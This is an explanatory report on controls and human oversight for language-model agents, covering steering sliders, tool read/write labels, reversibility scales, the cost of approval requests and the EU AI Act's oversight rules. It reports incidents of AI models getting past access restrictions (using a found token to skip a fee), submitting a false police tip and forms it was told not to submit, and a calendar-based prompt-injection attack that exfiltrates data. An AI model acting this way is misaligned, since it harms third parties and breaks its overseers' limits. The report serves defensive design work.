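To help with the gulf of evaluation, the software lets the user click a control and see which words it influenced. It compares each word's probability under the current settings with its probability when that control is set to zero. It marks the word green if the control made it clearly more likely, and red if the control made it clearly less likely but the model still used it. With the slider at 2, "Hi" has a probability of 80%, compared with 20% at zero, so it would be green.

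Zhang and colleagues compared the method with writing the desired level into the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". A second model rated the results on a seven-point scale. When the requested level rose by one point, the rated level rose by about 0.6 points with the new method and 0.3 with the written number. With perfect control, it would rise by 1. But the written number worked better for some qualities, including "friendly" and "generous". The test covered values of λ from −10 to 10, a much wider range than the slider offers, so it does not measure the slider's precision.

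The highlights are a rough guide too. When the researchers moved a slider, the probabilities of highlighted words changed in the expected direction 81% of the time, compared with 67% for unhighlighted words. For red words, it was only 58%.

Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts, using Malleable Prompting's sliders for one task and an ordinary chat for another. One of the tasks was to write an email about a schedule change and adapt it for a colleague, a manager and a client. Each version had four required features, such as a formal tone or bullet points. Participants achieved an average of 3.61 of these features with Malleable Prompting and 3.31 with chat. The difference in their sense of control was much larger, with average ratings of 6.25 out of 7 for Malleable Prompting and 4.08 for chat. They also felt better able to tell which change to the prompt had caused which change in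 the text (6.25 compared with 3.25).

The improvement may not be due to the sliders alone, because participants also had the highlights, a map of earlier versions and suggestions for improving their prompts, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these features. A much larger model, GPT-5.3, supplied the suggestions and picked out the phrases, while the chat version had only the small model that wrote the texts in both conditions. The wide gap between how much control people felt and how much closer they came to the target is another reason not to measure controllability by asking users.

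Participants made 530 controls, about half of them sliders, and 86% of their later adjustments were to sliders. Eleven of the twelve participants described trouble expressing degree in words. One had asked the chat to cut a text to half its length and got one a fifth as long as the original. Sliders also took some getting used to, and one participant first pushed a slider to its maximum to learn what the positions in between might mean.

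### Fixed controls and generated controls

Fixed controls are easy to learn because they stay in the same place and keep the same labels. The bookkeeper can find the "shorter" button without thinking, and the developer can test it before anyone uses it. But people have to work around a fixed control when they want something slightly different, as they did with Lehmann and Buschek's summary button.

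Generated controls can fit the situation. For a reply about a disputed invoice, a model might offer options to ask for a corrected bill, mention a late delivery or propose a new payment date. A newcomer might not have known that a customer can ask for a corrected bill. Some participants in the Microsoft study valued the generated options for raising possibilities they had not thought of. However, users have to read a new set of controls each time, and some of the same participants preferred the fixed set when they were short of time or the task was simple.

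A list of sensible options can also seem to cover everything important. If the model that writes the options for the forged invoice leaves out "check the account number", the newcomer has no reason to think of it. People may also accept suggestions easily. In Malleable Prompting, participants could have the software add preferences to a short prompt before sending it. They did so for 22 of their 24 first prompts and kept 93% of the words. They could have kept so many because the suggestions were good or because they could not be bothered to change them.

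Fixed controls have predictable positions and labels, but their effects may not be predictable. Several of the surprises in the Microsoft study came from the fixed set of controls. Each selection became text in a prompt, which the model could interpret differently from one request to the next.

A control can have a fully predictable effect if ordinary software carries it out. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built such controls for scoring large numbers of records. They first watched 12 practitioners try to correct a model's scores by chatting with it. One got different spreads of scores from the same prompt. Another wanted a firm cap on the scores of short essays but had no way to enforce it.

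In a system called Attune, a clinician might score simulated casualties in a training exercise from 1 to 4 for the severity of their injuries. A model compares the patients in pairs, and a separate program finds the scores that contradict as few of those comparisons as possible. If the clinician drags a patient from 1 to 3, the program must give that patient a 3, even if that contradicts the model's comparisons. The clinician can also set a target number of patients for each score, but the program doesn't have to meet these targets exactly.

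The researchers gave Attune and an ordinary scoring prompt the same written rules. Attune matched the experts' scores for 86% of the patients, compared with 78% for the prompt. It also did better on student essays (58% compared with 41%) and on the relevance of products to a search (62% compared with 56%). Part of this advantage comes from the way Attune compares records rather than from its controls. Before anyone supplied the rules, it was already ahead on the patients, by 60% to 36%. The method suits scores because a program can set a number directly, but it can't set a reply to "friendly" in the same way, so controls over tone have to work through the model.

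### Which users gain

The studies indicate that people who do not know what to ask for gain most from suggestions, while a slider helps those who know what they want but not how to express how much of it. In the Malleable Prompting study, one non-native English speaker said that they might not even know what result they wanted, and three other participants made similar comments. Eight of the twelve participants preferred to type for simple, well-defined tasks.

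Users still need some knowledge of the subject to choose among suggestions. One participant in the Microsoft study knew too little about a concept to tell which of the fixed settings would help them understand it. The newcomer could have the same trouble with a menu of payment terms. The bookkeeper would understand every item on the menu but might find a single button for their monthly reminder more useful.

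Participants in the Microsoft study also supported part of the claim that control should vary. They strongly agreed that what they need from an AI's explanation depends on their own expertise (6.56 out of 7), and agreed almost as strongly that it depends on the task's importance (6.13) and type (6.06). These answers concern explanations, where a poor choice wastes a little time. They do not show that the same people would recognize an important task or change the settings for it.

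None of these experiments can show which groups benefit most. The largest had 20 participants. Everyone in the Malleable Prompting study used language models daily, and 13 of the 16 people in the Microsoft comparison used AI tools regularly. Half of the AI Chains participants had never written a prompt, but all had seen a language model in use, and many had technical jobs. To show that newcomers gain more than experts, researchers would need enough of both to compare their improvement.

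The sessions lasted one to two hours, usually with a researcher watching. People can enjoy a new slider at first but ignore it a month later. Participants can also usually guess which of two systems the researchers built, and may rate it more generously as a result. Records of how people use these controls in their own work over months would be more convincing than another set of ratings.

### Controls that look like restrictions

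Almost all of these controls shape what a model writes. An on/off switch in Malleable Prompting, for instance, changes the probabilities of words, so the model can still write the kind of text the user switched off. This does not matter much in a blog post, because the user reads the text and can run the model again.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar controls could one day set how much initiative an agent takes or how freely it uses its tools. Lowering the initiative setting, like giving a written instruction, would make an unwanted payment less likely but not impossible.

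A switch labeled "ask before paying" looks the same whether it adds a sentence to the prompt or makes the payment software hold every transfer until someone approves it. If it only adds a sentence, it can fail the same way Summer Yue's instruction to her email agent did.

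## Looking up information and taking action

Payment software can hold every transfer for approval only if it can identify which tool calls are transfers. Most products start with a simpler distinction between tool calls that read information and those that change something. An office assistant can then search the mailbox freely but has to ask before it sends a message or pays a bill.

An action changes something outside the conversation, while a lookup should change nothing. In practice, most lookups leave some trace. Opening an email can mark it as read, and a web search leaves a record on the search company's servers. A reply the assistant writes in the chat window is not an action, because nothing outside the conversation changes until someone saves or sends it.

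### How products mark the difference

Since March 2025, developers who offer tools through the Model Context Protocol have been able to attach four yes-or-no labels to each tool. The software that runs the agent can read these labels before it makes a call. A post on the official blog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explains what they mean and how software might use them:

| Hint | Question it answers | Assumption if the developer leaves it out | Possible use |
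|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No | If yes, skip the approval request |
| Destructive | Can the tool destroy something, as opposed to only adding to it? | Yes | If yes, show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | If yes, try again after a failure |
| Open-world | Does the tool deal with outside parties or content? | Yes | If yes, check the results for untrustworthy content |

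The assumptions are cautious, but many developers leave the labels out, and products vary in how strictly they then assume the worst.

The protocol calls the labels hints because nobody guarantees that they are true. A tool labeled read-only can still delete files. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how software could use a label it could not trust. The protocol requires software to treat the hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted source, and each product decides which sources to trust. The blog recommends network controls or a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, for anything that needs a guarantee.

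Anthropic makes a similar division in Claude's connectors, which link the assistant to services such as email and file storage. According to Anthropic's help page, the settings group a connector's tools by type, such as read-only tools and write or delete tools. The owner of a company account can set each group or individual tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", and employees cannot override these settings. One suggested use is to let Claude search and summarize email but not send it. According to an Anthropic course for administrators, blocking all write and delete tools keeps a connector read-only.

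### The argument for letting lookups run

Ryze AI, a service that lets Claude manage advertising campaigns, suggests in its help pages leaving read-only tools on automatic, while tools that make changes wait for approval. It gives the usual reason, describing read-only tools as "Safe; nothing changes in your accounts".

A lookup arguably doesn't need approval, because it changes nothing and the person can correct any mistake by ignoring the result or searching again. Asking for approval wastes attention that the person could give to payments and deletions.

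The number of tool calls an agent makes lends some support to this argument. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, the connection through which other companies' software uses Claude. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 calls takes about four irreversible steps. A person who had to approve all 500 could easily miss those four.

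But the other 99.2% also include actions, such as file edits, that the user can often reverse. The figure is therefore more direct evidence for asking about irreversible steps than for asking about every action.

The share would probably be higher for an assistant that handles mail and payments. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, and programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that edit the same files repeatedly. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where possible, but privacy rules kept its researchers from inspecting customers' calls directly.

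### Private information

A lookup doesn't change the records, but it can reveal what is in them. If the office assistant opens the payroll file while searching for an invoice, the newcomer may find out what their colleagues earn, and closing the file does not undo that.

People seem to see some lookups this way. In Yan's experiment, 35% of the participants who approved or denied every step let the agent read recent bank transactions, and the same share let it permanently delete an old timesheet. But 88% let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, although that is an action and the task did not call for it either.

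In Anthropic's study of tool calls, some lookups also received higher risk estimates than some actions. Claude scored each call from 1, for no consequences if something goes wrong, to 10, for possible substantial harm, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records, a lookup, averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications, an action, averaged 3.6. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged only 1.7, even though sending a reminder can't be undone.

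Claude assigned these scores without fixed criteria for what each number meant, and Anthropic considers them more useful for comparing calls than for measuring the risk of any one call. Claude also judged each call separately and could not always tell a real task from a test. The researchers listed these groups as examples of high risk or high autonomy, so they are not typical lookups and actions. The comparison is still a reasonable counterexample to the idea that reading is always safer than acting, but it does not show how often either one causes harm.

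A lookup can also break a rule about who may see the data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It found an access token on a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query the agency's database instead of paying the fee. A rule that allows all lookups would have permitted this query.

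Some products do limit reading. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude's browser extension, Claude has to ask before opening a page on certain websites. Unify, which makes an assistant that works in a user's connected accounts, tags tools as "Sensitive data" or "Bulk data" as well as "Can change data" and "Destructive". But one of Unify's presets lets all read-only tools run without asking, so a user who chooses it has only two categories, read-only tools and all others.

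### Wrong answers that people act on

A person can correct a mistaken lookup only if they notice the mistake before relying on the result. Suppose a nurse treating a child asks an assistant for the dose of a drug, and the assistant finds the adult dose. A second search might find the right dose, but it can't help once the nurse has given the drug. Software that checks tool calls would find nothing wrong, because the assistant only looked up information and the nurse gave the drug.

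Asking the nurse to approve the drug database search would not have prevented this, because the mistake appeared only in the result. The assistant could have helped more by showing where the dose came from and which age group it was for, so that the nurse could check both before giving the drug. Lookup errors can do permanent harm, but asking permission to look is often the wrong remedy. Permission makes more sense for private information, because the harm can begin as soon as the agent opens the file.

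The forged invoice is more like the dose than the payroll file, because the agent can read the new account number accurately and the number does no harm until someone sends money to it. The best time to check the number is between the lookup and the payment, when the bookkeeper can compare it with the one on last month's transfer.

### Drafts and sent messages

The two-way split also groups actions with very different consequences. Saving a draft in the mailbox and sending it both change something, so both need a tool that can write. But the bookkeeper can reword or delete a draft, while the printer may read a sent message within seconds. If the assistant asks for approval to save the draft, it interrupts the bookkeeper over text they were going to read anyway.

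The protocol's destructive hint distinguishes tools that destroy things from tools that only add them, so it does not solve this problem. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so a developer could reasonably label the tool non-destructive. The same is true of a bank transfer, which only adds an entry to the account's history. Yet Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is emailing a customer. Software that relied on this hint alone could warn the bookkeeper before deleting an unwanted draft but not before sending it.

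The open-world hint would apply to sending an email, because the message goes to someone outside, but also to an ordinary web search. To distinguish the email from the search, the software would have to combine the hints and ask about tools that both change something and reach outside parties. Even then, the combined hints would not show whether the person can undo the change.

### When browsing becomes acting

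An email connector can offer searching and sending as separate tools, so a company can allow one and block the other. A web browser is harder to divide this way because an agent uses the same clicks and typing to search for information as it does to submit a form or fill in a payment page. Permission to use the browser can therefore cover both reading and acting.

The false police tip that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 came from an automated test on July 18, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was browsing the web with the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One of the pages was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the website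 gave no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

Bot Mutiny reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general. Sending the tip cost no money and deleted nothing, so this list of familiar dangerous actions did not cover it. But a false lead could harm other people by wasting detectives' time and raising a family's hopes.

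The tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. But Anthropic did not discover it until September 28 and told the police in October, a delay the department called "unacceptable". Anthropic believes that Claude was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, which may be right, but a detective who read the tip could not have known that.

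In another case Fortune describes, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website but submitted them anyway. In response to its findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior. This prevents false tips, but it also prevents all browsing, so a company can accept it in a test but not in a product that people use for research.

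Products offer users only rough controls over browsing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that its permission policies covered. The researchers could not set a permission policy for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates. Claude's extension lets the user allow a single action or choose "Always allow actions on this site". The second option grants permission by site, but the police website was safe to read and the problem was what the model did there.

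Software could instead ask the user to approve every form before submitting it. That would have stopped the tip, but many sites use forms for searches and filters, so the user would have to approve a lot of harmless ones. To ask only about forms with consequences, the software would have to work out what each form does.

### Lookups in combination

Two lookups that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined. The programmer Simon Willison says an agent has the "lethal trifecta" if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and send information out. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack on such an agent, in which researchers used a calendar tool and a tool that runs code, and hid instructions in the description of a calendar event. An agent that reads the event may follow the instructions, collect private data and send it to the attacker.

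Reading the calendar and reading the private data are both lookups, and sending the data out can look like one too. To open a web page, an agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain data. An attacker's instructions could make the office assistant open a page whose address includes the company's bank balance, which the attacker could then read in the server's records. An assistant that cannot send email, make payments or delete anything may still be able to leak data this way.

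The blog concludes that the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has. It suggests that software could block open-world tools once the agent has read private data in the same session. The office assistant could then read the payroll file, but after doing so it could not open a link from an invoice in that session.

For such a rule to work, the software has to know which tools return private data, and none of the four hints covers that. In March 2026, the protocol's community had five open proposals for new labels, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Companies that adopt agents want a richer set of labels, but many developers of autonomous agents see less need for them. These developers consider approval requests a nuisance and rely on sandboxes.

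### Labels for kind, sensitivity and reach

Yan classifies tools in three ways. *Action type* is what the tool can do: read or search, create, modify, delete, send, spend, run code, control something physical, handle credentials, or something else. A tool can have more than one of these labels. *Data sensitivity* is whether the tool handles information about health, identity or credentials, finances, location or personal communication. *Externality* is whether the tool's effects stay within the user's own files and accounts or extend to other people, money or the physical world.

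The office assistant's tool calls could have these labels:

| Tool call | Two-way split | Action type | Sensitive data | Effects extend to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the printer's opening hours | Read | Read | None | Nobody else |
| Read the company's bank transactions | Read | Read | Financial | Nobody else |
| Save a draft reply | Write | Create | Personal communication | Nobody else |
| Send the reply | Write | Send | Personal communication | Other people |
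| Pay the invoice | Write | Spend | Financial | Other people and money |

The sensitivity label separates the bank transactions from the opening hours, and the externality label separates the draft reply from the sent one. The false police tip would count as sending and as affecting other people, even though it was not destructive. The scheme has no label for whether the user can undo a step, although deleting, sending and spending are often hard to reverse. It also cannot flag the wrong dose, because the harm depends on what the nurse does with the answer.

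More labels are useful only if someone can assign them correctly to thousands of tools. Yan tested this on 120 tools, chosen from 538 to include ambiguous and high-stakes cases. Three people labeled each tool independently and mostly agreed, which suggests that the categories are reasonably clear. Yan then compared four automatic ways of assigning the action types:

| Method | All labels match | Main label matches |
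|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the tool's description | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| Broad read, write or admin scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Labels copied from the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The scopes in the third row are broad permission levels of the kind many services offer to outside apps. Yan assigned each tool to a level and then gave it all the action types that belong to that level. The two results are so far apart because a scope that allows writing can cover creating, changing and sending, so it often includes the right label along with several wrong ones. The 16.7% shows that scopes give little information about what kind of change a tool makes, not that they usually misclassify reading as writing.

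The comparison also leaves out sensitivity and externality because the three simpler methods do not usefully predict them. A read scope does not distinguish bank transactions from opening hours, so including sensitivity would probably have favored the language model even more.

The language model's result slightly overstates its accuracy, because Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to improve its instructions. It matched all the action labels for 69.0% of the other 100. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

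These errors affect rules that depend on the labels. Yan simulated rules that each forbade one type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on their own.

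The model also relies on the description written by each tool's developer, so a misleading description could mislead it as easily as a false read-only hint could mislead other software. The people who labeled the tools saw only the same descriptions, so the test measured agreement about what the tools appear to do. Yan did not test descriptions written to deceive.

The two-way split is cruder, but a service can enforce it with a read-only login, without interpreting any labels. Such a login suits an assistant that only finds and summarizes information, as long as it doesn't handle private data or can't send that data out. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that about 17% of users turn on GitHub's read-only mode.

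An assistant that has to write data as well as read it needs the finer labels, within the limits its login sets. The company could let it save drafts without asking, require approval to open the payroll file or send a message, and give its login no access to payments. Even correct labels would not settle every case, because they describe a tool rather than a particular use of it. The tool that sends a test message to the bookkeeper's own address can also send the payroll file to every customer, so the software must check the recipient and attachment in each call to distinguish the two.

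## Matching control to what is at stake

The stakes of an action depend on how likely it is to be wrong, how large the loss would be, whether anyone can undo it, who bears the harm, and how much time there is to step in. A bill with the printer's usual account number is almost certainly genuine, while one with a new number may be a forgery. The bookkeeper has days to cancel a transfer scheduled for Friday but no time to cancel an instant one. If the assistant pays a forger, the company loses money, but if it emails the payroll file to a customer, it harms employees who had no part in the task.

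How easily an action can be undone doesn't always match how much harm it does. Nobody can unsend a thank-you note, but sending one by mistake does almost no harm. A company may restore a deleted customer database in full and still lose a day's business.

### Scales of impact and reversibility

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) developed a scale for actions in phone apps. They drafted a list of possible effects and revised it in workshops with 12 specialists at a large technology company. The draft covered effects on the user but not on other people, so they added a category for those. They also replaced a simple scale of reversibility with a more detailed one. A user can switch off dark mode at any time, but may have only two minutes to retract a message. An order is easy to cancel until it ships, and restoring a deleted account may take a call to customer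 service.

Fifteen people then recorded actions that they thought users would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Trained annotators rated how much control they would want over each one. Although the actions were chosen because they seemed worrying, the annotators would have let the agent carry out 27% of the 209 usable ones without asking. They would have wanted to confirm 49% first and insisted on doing the other 24% themselves.

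Two annotators working separately agreed on the overall rating 95% of the time but chose the same category of reversibility only 55.5% of the time. People may find it easier to say how much control they want than whether an action can be undone. The best of the 2024 models that Zhang, Schoop and colleagues tested matched the overall ratings 58% of the time, though newer models would probably do better. The tested models often overrated the impact of actions, a mistake that would make an agent interrupt people unnecessarily. One model judged that clearing a calculator's empty history was significant.

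Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, concentrate on reversibility and suggest a default policy for each level. The examples in the right-hand column apply their scale to the office assistant:

| Class | Meaning | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Act | Search the mailbox |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
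| R2 | A further step makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Place an order that the company can cancel for a small fee |
| R3 | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Remove a colleague's access to the files |
| R4 | Nobody can take it back or make up for it | Never act without authorization | Email the payroll file to a customer |

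An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and the change must not have been seen or acted on by an outsider. If the assistant puts the wrong prices on the company's website and a customer reads them, the action fails the last condition even if the page is later corrected. Restoring a saved copy can also erase what a colleague has added since.

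The scale is hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then rated 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the draft class for only 75. Most of the other 73 ratings were higher than the drafts. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who would see a change and who could reverse it. Whether closing a browser tab can be fully reversed, for example, depends on the browser. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a simple form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

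The scales also disagree about ordinary email. Waghmare and Sufi put any message to an outsider in R4, their highest class. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which studies when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, sorts an office agent's tool calls into four risk tiers. It puts an external email one tier below deleting a recurring calendar event, which the user could probably enter again. Waghmare and Sufi's scale is based only on whether someone can take the action back, while the other also accounts for how far its effects reach. If followed literally, the R4 policy would require authorization for every thank-you note to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility is no substitute for severity.

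*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) ranks twelve classes of action by risk. Judged by its actions alone, an unsupervised agent that only reads data is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for a person to approve with one click, though sensitive data can raise the reading agent's risk considerably. Steps that extend an agent's powers, such as giving credentials to another agent, rank near the top. Such a step may do no damage itself, but it makes later losses more likely or larger.

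### When asking is worth the interruption

A scale can rank actions, but it can't determine whether a request is worth the trouble, because that also depends on the person who answers it. Let *p* be the chance that the action is unwanted and *L* the loss if it goes ahead. Without a request, the average loss is *p* × *L*. Let *d* be the person's catch rate, the share of unwanted actions they stop, and *c* the cost of interrupting them. With a request, the average loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the company also pays *c*. Asking is therefore worth it when:

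*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the assistant's payments are unwanted, each unwanted payment loses $500, and each approval request costs $1 of a reviewer's time. If the reviewer catches 90% of unwanted payments, each request saves 0.01 × 0.9 × $500 = $4.50 on average, well above its cost. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, a rate that researchers have measured for people answering approval requests, each request saves only $0.68. The savings exceed the cost only when the reviewer catches more than 20% of unwanted payments.

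It is still unsafe to let the payment run when the only reviewer is a weak one. The request reduces the average loss only from $5 to $4.32. The company would do better to change the other numbers. A payment limit reduces *L*, a list of approved suppliers reduces *p*, and a request that shows last month's account number beside the new one may raise *d*.

*L* is lower when a payment can be reversed. If the company can recover the money in 80% of cases and each attempt costs $20, the average loss from an unwanted payment falls from $500 to $120. A request to the careful reviewer then saves $1.08, barely more than the request costs. But this assumes that someone notices the mistake while the money can still be recovered. If the bank can recall a transfer only within three days and the bookkeeper checks the statement once a month, *L* stays close to $500.

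The rule works better when applied to individual calls than to whole tools. Suppose one in 10,000 of the printer's usual invoices is forged, but one in 20 invoices with a new account number is. If each invoice is for $500, the average loss on a usual one is five cents, so even a perfect reviewer is not worth a dollar. The average loss on an invoice with a new account number is $25, and asking the weak reviewer saves $3.40 on average.

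### Objections to the rule

Hardly anyone knows *p* or *L*, but a rough estimate is often enough. A company can estimate *p* from the actions its staff deny or later reverse, though this misses the mistakes nobody noticed. For a $40,000 bill, asking the careful reviewer is worth a dollar if the chance of an unwanted payment is above one in 36,000. For a $40 bill, the chance has to be above one in 36, so few people would need exact data to treat the two bills differently.

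Rough figures are less useful against an attacker, who can wait until the company has recorded months of correct payments before sending the forgery. A low *p* in the past does not rule this out, so the company still needs to limit how much it can lose on a single payment.

Wrongly denied actions also have a cost. If the reviewer refuses a share *f* of the payments that should go through, and each refusal costs *V*, the right-hand side of the rule becomes *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *V*. With 2% of good payments refused at a cost of $50 each, this comes to $1.99, and asking the careful reviewer is still worthwhile. If each refusal delays an urgent order and costs $500, it comes to $10.90, and asking costs more than it saves. Many refusals cost little because the printer sends a reminder and the company pays a few days late.

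Each request can also lower the catch rate for the next one, and *c* should include that cost even though it can't be seen in any single request. Suppose the reviewer's other payments that day carry a combined average loss of $100 before review. If one more request lowers the catch rate on them by one percentage point, it costs an extra dollar, which doubles *c* in the example. A request that looks worthwhile by itself may therefore not be worth adding to a long queue.

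Asking less often has its own cost. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded test runs of an older Claude model, some of which contained planted attacks, and counted when different rules would have asked for approval. They could identify the attacker's action in 29 of the successful attacks:

| Rule | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions that triggered a request |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
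| Ask about anything that writes | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Ask about irreversible or costly steps, and about sending data out after reading any | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only about severe actions cut requests by 43% but missed half the attacks that the broader write rule would have flagged. The last rule flagged the other 11 because it treated opening a web page as a possible way to leak data. It added almost no requests, but the researchers had hoped it would reduce them. The counts show only when a request would have appeared, and a reviewer who catches 13.6% of unwanted actions would still approve most of the 29.

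Finally, an agent can harm people who never agreed to its use. When Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, it could have harmed detectives and a grieving family, not the agent's user. A company that counts only its own losses would set *L* near zero. It could include other people's losses, but it has little reason to, and some harms, such as the exposure of a medical record, have no agreed price. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that people who never delegated anything to an agent need their own way to challenge what it did. A customer should be able to get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent software. This helps after the harm, but to protect these people beforehand, someone other than the user has to set a minimum level of control.

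### How the EU's AI Act scales oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets such a minimum for the AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, from an online edition that includes the 2026 amendments, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers are the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own name. The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the organization that uses it, or do both.

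The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These abilities should help them catch more errors. They must also have the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Those powers can limit the harm when they miss an error.

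Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. One of them may be the person operating the system. The Act's explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match.

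The asking rule shows why the law reserves a second check for special cases. If two reviewers each catch 90% of errors independently, together they catch 99%. For the $500 payment, the second reviewer saves another 45 cents on average but costs a dollar. If the loss were $50,000, the second reviewer would save $45. These figures assume that the reviewers work independently, which is presumably why the law requires separate confirmation. A second person who sees that a colleague has already approved the match may catch few additional errors.

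The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in one of these areas could lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so the level of control does not depend only on the stakes for the person identified.

Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a hiring tool has an override button, but to find out whether recruiters use it when they should, a tester would have to give them some wrong recommendations and count how many they reject.

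No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that Cooley dates to July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists delays in technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems.

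### Which language-model tools count as high-risk

Most high-risk language-model tools will qualify as such because of their purpose. The law firm Freshfields finds that, in the European Commission's examples, AI is high-risk where it materially influences decisions about people's access to jobs, education, credit or benefits, or about their rights and freedoms. A language model that ranks job applicants or assesses a person's credit would normally qualify. An assistant that only drafts letters to the printer and pays its invoices would not. The Act can therefore require more oversight for filling a weekend job than for making a $40,000 payment, because it takes into account harm to people other than the user.

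Some systems within the listed areas are exempt from the high-risk label, such as one that only performs a narrow procedural task like sorting incoming applications by date. Adding a person who approves each decision does not make a system exempt. Arthur Cox, another law firm, explains that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect its classification. The law requires human oversight of high-risk systems. US rules on clinical software, by contrast, also depend on who the user is.

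General-purpose assistants are the hardest to classify because the same product can summarize a contract and compare job applicants. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers advertise their products for recruitment or legal research, and that a sentence in the terms of service may not be enough to exclude those uses.

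A company that uses an assistant can also take on the provider's duties under the Act if it changes the assistant's intended purpose. Suppose a developer sells the office assistant only for correspondence and bills, and clearly rules out recruitment. If the company then sets it up to choose among applicants for the newcomer's job, the company may have to meet the provider's obligations, including the design requirements of Article 14.

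## Asking the person to approve each action

Most agent products rely on approval requests for oversight, so a lot depends on the catch rate of the people who answer them.

### From the pause to the decision

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first checks each tool call, such as a command to run a project's tests, against the user's settings. If the settings don't determine whether the call may run, Claude Code shows the user a dialog. The example dialog in Anthropic's documentation has a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"

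The user can say yes once, say yes for longer, or say no. How long the answer lasts depends on the type of action. These are the main possibilities, with equivalents for the office assistant:

| Answer | How long it lasts | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | This call only | Pay this invoice |
| Yes to all file edits | Until the session ends | Save drafts freely for the rest of this session |
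| Yes, and don't ask again for this command | Future sessions in the same project | Search the mailbox freely from now on |
| No | This call only | Do not pay this invoice |

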